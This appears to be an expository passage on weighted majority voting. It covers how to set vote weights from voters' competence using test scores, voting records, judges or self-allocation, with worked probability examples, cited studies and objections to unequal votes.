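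When the best *k* members decide by majority vote instead, Berend and colleagues prove that the odd values of *k* can rank in any order of accuracy. For example, if one member has competence 0.8 and four have competence 0.66, the best member alone is right with probability 0.800, the best three with probability 0.795 and all five with probability 0.822. An organiser who adds members in order of competence, and stops when the next pair doesn't improve accuracy, would stop at one person and miss the better committee of five. It is safer to calculate the accuracy for every odd size.

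### When simple majority is good enough

Shapley and Grofman suspected that simple majority might be close to optimal in large groups. Baharad, Nitzan and Segal-Halevi (2022), in *One person, one weight*, tested this by simulating large groups with various skills. They found that optimal weighted voting almost always selects the same option as a simple majority, and that the optimal weights are usually equal or nearly so. Their concern is political, since weighted voting seems to give power to a competent minority, but they argue that in practice it would seldom overturn the majority's choice.

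The agreement between outcomes follows from the error rates, because with two options the rules can disagree only if one of them is wrong. For 25 voters drawn from 0.5 to 1, simple majority is wrong on 0.34% of questions on average and the weighted rule on 0.026%, so they disagree on fewer than four questions in a thousand. Whether simple majority is nearly optimal depends on how serious a mistake is, since it still makes about thirteen times as many mistakes as the weighted rule. The finding about equal weights can't hold for every distribution, since on the interval from 0.5 to 1 a quarter of voters have log-odds weights below 0.52 and another quarter have weights above 1.94.

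Small groups can lose more accuracy, and medical diagnosis provides some evidence from real decisions. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Diagnoses* describes a study that Ralf Kurvers and colleagues published in 2016. They used more than 20,000 diagnoses of breast and skin cancer by over 140 doctors to calculate each doctor's accuracy and simulate group decisions. The simulated groups followed either the majority or the most confident doctor. Groups did better than their best member only when the members were similarly accurate. When accuracy differed too much, the group did worse than its best doctor, regardless of the group's size or how accurate that doctor was.

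The earlier odds test for adding two voters determines how similar the members need to be. If three doctors make independent errors and the best has competence 0.8, two colleagues who are as good as each other must each have competence above 0.667 for the majority to beat the best doctor.

A group that knows its members' accuracy can do better by weighting each vote by the log-odds of the voter's competence than by relying on its best diagnostician. Kurvers recommends relying on the best diagnostician when members are very unequal, which is good advice if the group can only choose between the two rules in the study. Suppose one doctor has competence 0.9 and four have 0.7. Simple majority is right with probability 0.890 and the best doctor with probability 0.900. With log-odds weights, the four colleagues overrule the best doctor only when they are unanimous, which raises accuracy to 0.917.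 This calculation assumes independent errors, which is doubtful for doctors who look at the same image.

*Combining independent decisions increases diagnostic accuracy of reading lumbosacral radiographs* found the same pattern in X-ray and magnetic resonance images of the lower spine. Pooled ratings were generally better than the average rater's, but they beat the best rater's only when the raters performed at similar levels. The paper recommends pooling ratings when nobody knows how good the individual raters are.

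## Weighting votes when competence must be estimated

Log-odds weights require every voter's exact competence, but a real group has at best some evidence of it, such as test scores, a record of past votes, the opinion of someone who knows the members, or the members' assessments of their own abilities. All of these contain errors, and badly estimated weights can lead to less accurate decisions than equal weights.

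### Equal weights under ignorance

Suppose a group knows only that its members' competences are drawn separately from the interval 0.5 to 1. It has no information that distinguishes one member from another, so only the number of votes on each side can matter. Each member's expected competence is 0.75, so each vote triples the odds on its option. Every member therefore has the same log-odds weight, and no rule is more accurate than simple majority.

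Karotkin (1996) proved in *Justification of the simple majority and chairman rules* that simple majority is optimal when voters' competences are completely unknown, and under some kinds of partial information about their distribution. Abramowitz and Mattei (2022) treat majority voting in *Distributed Weighting of Experts* as the only reasonable method when nothing is known about the voters. The ignorance must be about which voters are more competent, because a group that knows its mean competence is below one half should choose the option with fewer votes.

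Unequal weights reduce accuracy if they go to the wrong voters. For five correctly ranked voters with competences drawn from 0.5 to 1, the best fixed rule uses weights of 2, 1, 1, 1 and 0, and raises average accuracy from 0.896 with equal weights to 0.932. If the group ranks its members at random, the same rule lowers accuracy to 0.844, a loss of 0.052 compared with the gain of 0.036 from a correct ranking.

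### Weights from test scores

Suppose a voter answers ten test questions and gets nine right. The obvious estimate of their competence is 0.9, which gives a log-odds weight of 2.20. But a voter with competence 0.7 would get nine or ten right about 15% of the time. The exact 95% confidence interval for the first voter's competence runs from 0.555 to 0.997, and the corresponding weights run from 0.22 to 5.98.

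The competence interval helps narrow this down. If every competence from 0.5 to 1 was equally likely before the test, Bayes' rule shows how likely each is afterwards. The probability that the voter's next answer is right is the average of these competences, weighted by their new probabilities. For a voter who got nine out of ten right, this average is 0.836, which gives a log-odds weight of 1.63. If each voter's competence is drawn separately, the votes are independent given the scores, so these weights are the best the group can use.

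| Right out of 10 | Raw competence | Raw weight | Tempered competence | Tempered weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.0 | infinite | 0.917 | 2.40 |
| 9 | 0.9 | 2.20 | 0.836 | 1.63 |
| 8 | 0.8 | 1.39 | 0.760 | 1.15 |
| 7 | 0.7 | 0.85 | 0.697 | 0.83 |
| 6 | 0.6 | 0.41 | 0.648 | 0.61 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.613 | 0.46 |

A voter who scored nine outweighs five voters who scored six under raw weights, but only two of them under tempered weights. A narrower interval tempers the scores further. Nine right out of ten gives an estimated competence of 0.799 if the interval is 0.6 to 0.9, and 0.757 if it is 0.7 to 0.8, where even an excellent score barely changes the estimate because no voter can be far from average. If the interval is 0 to 1, the calculation reduces to adding one right and one wrong answer to the record, so nine out of ten becomes ten out of twelve, or 0.833.

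For three voters with competences drawn from 0.5 to 1, tempered weights from a ten-question test raise average accuracy from 0.844 to 0.863. This is about half the gain from knowing the competences exactly, which would raise accuracy to 0.883.

A very short test can improve accuracy by almost nothing or by a great deal, depending on the interval. If five voters with competence drawn from 0.5 to 1 each answer one test question, the best weights raise average accuracy by less than a tenth of a percentage point. If the interval is 0 to 1, simple majority is no better than a coin toss, but reversing the votes of everyone who got the test question wrong makes five voters right with probability 0.790. This works because even one answer is some evidence of whether a voter's competence is above or below one half.

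### What the guarantees require

Berend and Kontorovich point out that no way of turning scores into decisions is optimal for every possible competence profile, so a group that doesn't assume an interval has no best rule. With a prior distribution, such as a uniform distribution over an interval, an optimal rule exists, but they couldn't calculate how often it errs and left this as an open problem.

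For short tests without a prior, they suggest using the voter's score minus one half as the weight. It approximates the log-odds weight near one half, up to a constant factor, and never becomes infinite. They prove that the group's probability of error is then at most

$$\exp\left[-\frac{8}{n}\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(p_i-\tfrac12\big)^2\Big)^2\right]$$

even if each voter has answered a single question. If competences are spread evenly from 0 to 1, the limit is *e*^(−*n*/18), which is below 0.4% for 101 voters. The price of this safety is that the rule can't take full advantage of one outstanding member, since nobody's weight can exceed one half.

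For long tests, Berend and Kontorovich use the raw log-odds weights. A perfect score still gives an infinite weight, and if both sides have infinite weight, they count the decision as an error. Once the tests are long enough, the error still falls at the same guaranteed rate as when competences are known. Their formula for a sufficient test length is very conservative. For 25 voters with competence 0.9, it requires about 6,800 questions per voter to make it 95% likely that every weight is within 0.5 of its true value. A normal approximation suggests that about 400 would be enough.

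All of this assumes that the test questions are like the questions the group will vote on. A score on easy questions overestimates competence on hard ones, no matter how long the test is.

### Voting records without known answers

Many groups have long records of votes but never learn who was right. In 1983, Bernard Grofman and Scott Feld proposed treating the majority's choice as correct and estimating each voter's competence by how often they agreed with it. *Beyond Condorcet* (Baharad, Goldberger and colleagues, 2012) notes that this method can be inconsistent, because the unequal weights it produces may overturn some of the majority decisions that were assumed correct when estimating competence.

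Their solution is to repeat the calculation until it settles:

1. Start with a guess at each voter's competence, for instance from agreement with the majority.
2. For each past question, use Bayes' rule to calculate how likely each option is to be correct, given the votes and the current competences.
3. Replace each voter's competence with the average probability that their votes were right.
4. Go back to the second step until the numbers stop changing.

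The procedure is a case of the expectation–maximisation algorithm, a standard statistical method for data with missing values. It nearly always ends at a local maximum of the likelihood, and in simulations this was usually the global maximum. It also works when some votes are missing.

Agreement can reveal competence because two independent voters agree more often if both are good. Their rate of agreement is

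$$\tfrac12+2\big(p_i-\tfrac12\big)\big(p_j-\tfrac12\big)$$

Three voters with competences 0.9, 0.7 and 0.6 agree in pairs on 66%, 58% and 54% of questions. Those rates are enough to work out the competences, except that 0.1, 0.3 and 0.4 would produce the same rates. Baharad and colleagues rule out the second solution by assuming that a unanimous vote is more likely to be right than wrong.

In this group, agreement with the majority gives competence estimates of 0.85, 0.81 and 0.73. These estimates rank the voters correctly but are too close together, so under the weights they imply, the group still decides by simple majority, which is right with probability 0.834. With a long enough record, the repeated calculation recovers the true competences, and the group learns to follow its best member, who is right with probability 0.9. The record must be long because distinguishing an agreement rate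 of 54% from one of 50% with reasonable confidence takes about 600 questions.

Baharad and colleagues simulated voters whose competences were spread almost symmetrically around one half. With weights estimated from enough past votes, accuracy came close to 1 in conditions where simple majority reached about 0.7.

The method works only if each voter's competence stays the same across questions and, most importantly, voters' errors are independent. Suppose two voters with competence 0.6 always vote alike because they read the same newspaper, while a third voter with competence 0.7 decides independently. The agreement rates then imply that the pair are always right and that the third voter's competence is 0.54. Without known answers, it is impossible to tell from these three voters' records whether the pair agree because they know the answers or because they make the same mistakes.

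### Judges who rate the voters

A conference chair who knows the reviewers can weight their opinions without any formal record. Abramowitz and colleagues model this with a judge who doesn't vote but has some level of competence, as each voter does. The judge estimates each voter's competence as the rate at which the two would agree, and uses these estimates to assign log-odds weights.

By the formula for agreement, a judge whose competence is above one half estimates every voter's competence on the correct side of one half and ranks the voters correctly. The estimates are all too close to one half, but this wouldn't change any decision if it shrank all the weights in the same proportion. In the paper's example, the voters have competences 0.6, 0.6, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.9. Under the true log-odds weights, the best voter decides alone, and accuracy is 0.9. A judge with competence 0.6 assigns weights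 of about 0.08, 0.08, 0.08, 0.16 and 0.32, so the other four can overrule the best voter if they are unanimous. Accuracy is then 0.898, against 0.82 for simple majority. Only a judge with competence above 0.962 would assign weights that reproduce the optimal rule, which would raise accuracy by only about 0.002.

The model assumes that judges know the agreement rates exactly, which makes mediocre judges look better than they are. A judge with competence 0.6 agrees with the best voter on 58% of questions and with the weakest on 52%, and would need to compare answers on roughly 500 questions to tell the two apart. A judge with competence 0.51 agrees with them on 50.8% and 50.2% of questions, and would need closer to 50,000 questions.

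The judge can be one of the original five voters or a sixth person. The simulations compare both arrangements with simple majority voting among the original five. They draw all competences, including the judge's, from the same uniform interval.

| Interval | Five voters, no judge | Four voters and a judge | Five voters and a judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 to 1 | 0.762 | 0.661 | 0.673 |
| 0.4 to 1 | 0.836 | 0.760 | 0.776 |
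| 0.5 to 1 | 0.897 | 0.913 | 0.936 |
| 0.6 to 1 | 0.942 | 0.940 | 0.958 |
| 0.7 to 1 | 0.973 | 0.965 | 0.978 |

Turning a voter into a judge helps only when the interval starts at one half. In the first two rows, the judge may be worse than chance and then gives good voters negative weights and bad voters positive ones. On the interval from 0.4 to 1, the judge is worse than chance one time in six. The figure of 0.776 is about what we would expect if the group is right 91% of the time under a good judge and 9% under a bad one. In the last two rows, the voters are so good and so similar that losing one vote lowers accuracy more than the weights raise it.

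Having several judges protects against a bad one. When competences range from 0.4 to 1, five voters reach an accuracy of 0.869 with two judges, 0.899 with three and 0.915 with ten. When every judge is better than chance, a second judge adds nothing, since the first already ranks the voters correctly. Abramowitz and colleagues conclude that conferences with several layers of chairs might do better with a flatter structure. The advice depends on competences being uniformly distributed. When competences lie above one half and high ones are rare, replacing one voter with a single judge always improved accuracy in their simulations. In one case, four voters and a judge reached 0.831, compared with 0.797 for five voters.

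### Voters who choose their own weights

People often have some idea of which questions they understand. Bradley and Thompson propose a rule that uses this knowledge when a group has several questions to decide. Each voter receives as many votes as there are questions and may put several on one question and none on another.

They test the rule with five questions and five levels of competence: 0.125, 0.279, 0.49, 0.701 and 0.855. Every voter has each level on exactly one question, and on each question a fifth of the group has each level. In a mild version of the rule, voters put 0, 1, 1, 1 and 2 votes on the five questions, from their worst question to their best. In a concentrated version, they put 0, 0, 0, 2 and 3. The table gives accuracy on a single question.

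| Voters | Simple majority | Mild version | Concentrated version | Log-odds weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.48 | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.92 |
| 15 | 0.47 | 0.86 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| 105 | 0.40 | about 1 | about 1 | about 1 |

Raising every competence level by 0.02 lifts the mean above one half, but a simple majority of 105 voters still has only a 0.60 probability of being correct. In the concentrated version with five voters, the member with three votes always outvotes the member with two, so the group follows whoever knows most about each question.

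Much of the gain comes from levels far below one half, where a voter does best to abstain. With levels of 0.55, 0.65, 0.75, 0.85 and 0.95, simple majority already reaches an accuracy of 0.911. Voters who divide their votes among their questions in proportion to their log-odds weights, rounded to whole votes, would cast 0, 1, 1, 1 and 2 votes respectively. This raises accuracy to 0.958, the same as with exact log-odds weights.

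The rule requires voters who want the right answer, make independent errors and can rank their own competence across questions. They don't need to know how they compare with anyone else. In the example, all voters are also equally good overall. If one voter were the best on every question, the rule would give that voter no more influence than the others.

In two papers from February 2026, voters judge their own competence from evidence rather than intuition. In *Epistemic Filtering and Collective Hallucination* (Karge 2026), each voter first answers a series of practice questions and privately learns which answers were right. The voter uses these results to update a belief about their own competence, and votes on the final question only if confident enough that their competence exceeds one half. Karge's intended application is language models, which often give a confident wrong answer when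 they could answer "I don't know", but the mathematics applies to any voters.

In one simulated group, half the voters have competence 0.75 and half have 0.35, and each answers 19 practice questions. With a uniform prior and a confidence threshold of one half, voters take part if they get at least ten right. About 99% of the stronger half and about 9% of the weaker half do so, which raises mean competence from 0.55 in the whole group to about 0.72 among those who vote. For a group of fifty, a normal approximation puts accuracy at about 0.78 if everyone votes and above 0.99 if those with fewer than ten right abstain. If the threshold is too high, many good voters also abstain and accuracy falls.

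Karge also proves a lower limit on accuracy, but in this example the limit is only about 0.17. The limit gets weaker when practice is very long, even though more practice gives voters a better idea of their competence. The method requires feedback on every practice question, constant competence, and independent errors.

In *Endogenous Epistemic Weighting under Heterogeneous Information* (Manfredi, 2026), participants write test questions about the issue, review one another's questions and then take a short test. Their scores determine the weights of their votes, up to a limit. Manfredi proves that when competences differ, any weights that rise with competence increase the expected lead of the correct option, provided the average weight stays the same.

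A larger expected lead doesn't guarantee better decisions. If one voter has competence 0.8 and four have 0.7, giving all the weight to the first raises the expected lead from 2.2 votes to 3 but lowers accuracy from 0.863 to 0.8. Manfredi acknowledges this gap and addresses it with calculations for 501 voters and ten-question tests, in which the weights studied raised accuracy, most when mean competence was near one half. Those calculations assume that test scores reflect competence in the vote. This is doubtful because the proposed scoring deducts marks for wrong answers. Someone who gets six out of ten four-option questions right scores 0.47, and under the log-odds version their vote would count slightly against the option they chose.

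### Objections to unequal votes

The first worry is that people misjudge competence, including their own. Bradley and Thompson reply that systematic misjudgement is implausible on evolutionary grounds. They also cite Justin Kruger and David Dunning's finding that people's estimates of their own ability in logic and humour rise with their actual ability, even though the worst overestimate themselves and the best underestimate themselves. The evolutionary argument is weak, since committees seldom face questions that people evolved to answer. The psychological evidence is better but doesn't extend to every subject, since the same study found no such relationship for grammar. In the example with competence levels from 0.55 to 0.95, voters who placed their extra votes at random would lower accuracy from 0.911 to 0.851.

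Unequal weights can also be abused. Whoever sets the weights can favour allies, and Bradley and Thompson think a committee with that power would lack legitimacy unless everybody could see how competent each voter was. Electing the experts raises the same problem, because some people recognise expertise better than others, so the case for weighting would apply to that election too. Letting voters distribute their own votes avoids the committee. Scored tests are harder to protect, since someone has to choose the questions, and Manfredi's analysis excludes manipulation of the test. Weights based on agreement give an ambitious member a reason to vote with the expected majority. Baharad and colleagues answer that members who all want the right decision have no reason to do this, but that doesn't address members with other aims.

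The third objection is about equal standing, and greater accuracy alone can't answer it. People who must live under a decision may have a claim to an equal say in it, however much they know. Bradley and Thompson respect this claim by giving everyone the same number of votes, although they admit that a voter who is worse than chance on everything would have to abstain throughout. Manfredi limits the weights and suggests measuring how unequal they are, but accepts that neither step justifies the inequality. The objection is strongest for elections, weak for a panel of radiologists, whose patients want the correct diagnosis, and irrelevant to a set of sensors.

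Bradley and Thompson also consider why voters who care only about the truth wouldn't tell one another how competent they are and use log-odds weights. They reply that voters who knew one another's competence would revise their opinions and probably agree without a vote. In practice, people know they are better at one subject than another, but not how much better they are than a colleague.

### Choosing between equal and unequal weights

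A group with scored records can first check whether its members' scores vary more than they would by chance. If all members were equally competent, with a mean score of *s̄* on *M* questions each, the variance of their scores would be about *s̄*(1 − *s̄*)/*M*. Any excess over this is an estimate of *v*, the variance of competence among the members. If there is no clear excess, the scores give no reason to depart from equal weights.

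If there is an excess, the question is whether the records are long enough. A tempered estimate of competence is roughly an average of the voter's own score and the group's mean, and the two count equally when the number of scored questions is

$$M_0=\frac{m(1-m)-v}{v}$$

where *m* is the mean competence. This number is 8 for competences spread from 0.5 to 1, 24 for 0.6 to 0.9, 71 for 0.5 to 0.7 and 224 for 0.7 to 0.8. With far fewer questions than this, tempered weights are nearly equal anyway, and raw weights mostly reflect luck.

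As a final test, the group can estimate weights from half of its record and compare the weighted vote with simple majority on the other half, which played no part in setting the weights. If the two rules disagree on 6% of questions, it takes about 600 questions to detect a difference in accuracy of two percentage points. A group should use unequal weights if the weighted vote is more accurate in this test and its members have no claim to an equal say. If the record is too short to decide, simple majority is the safer choice when the members are known to be better than chance on average. When that is in doubt, even a few scored answers from each voter are worth collecting, because counting the vote of someone who is usually wrong can do more damage than using a slightly inaccurate weight.
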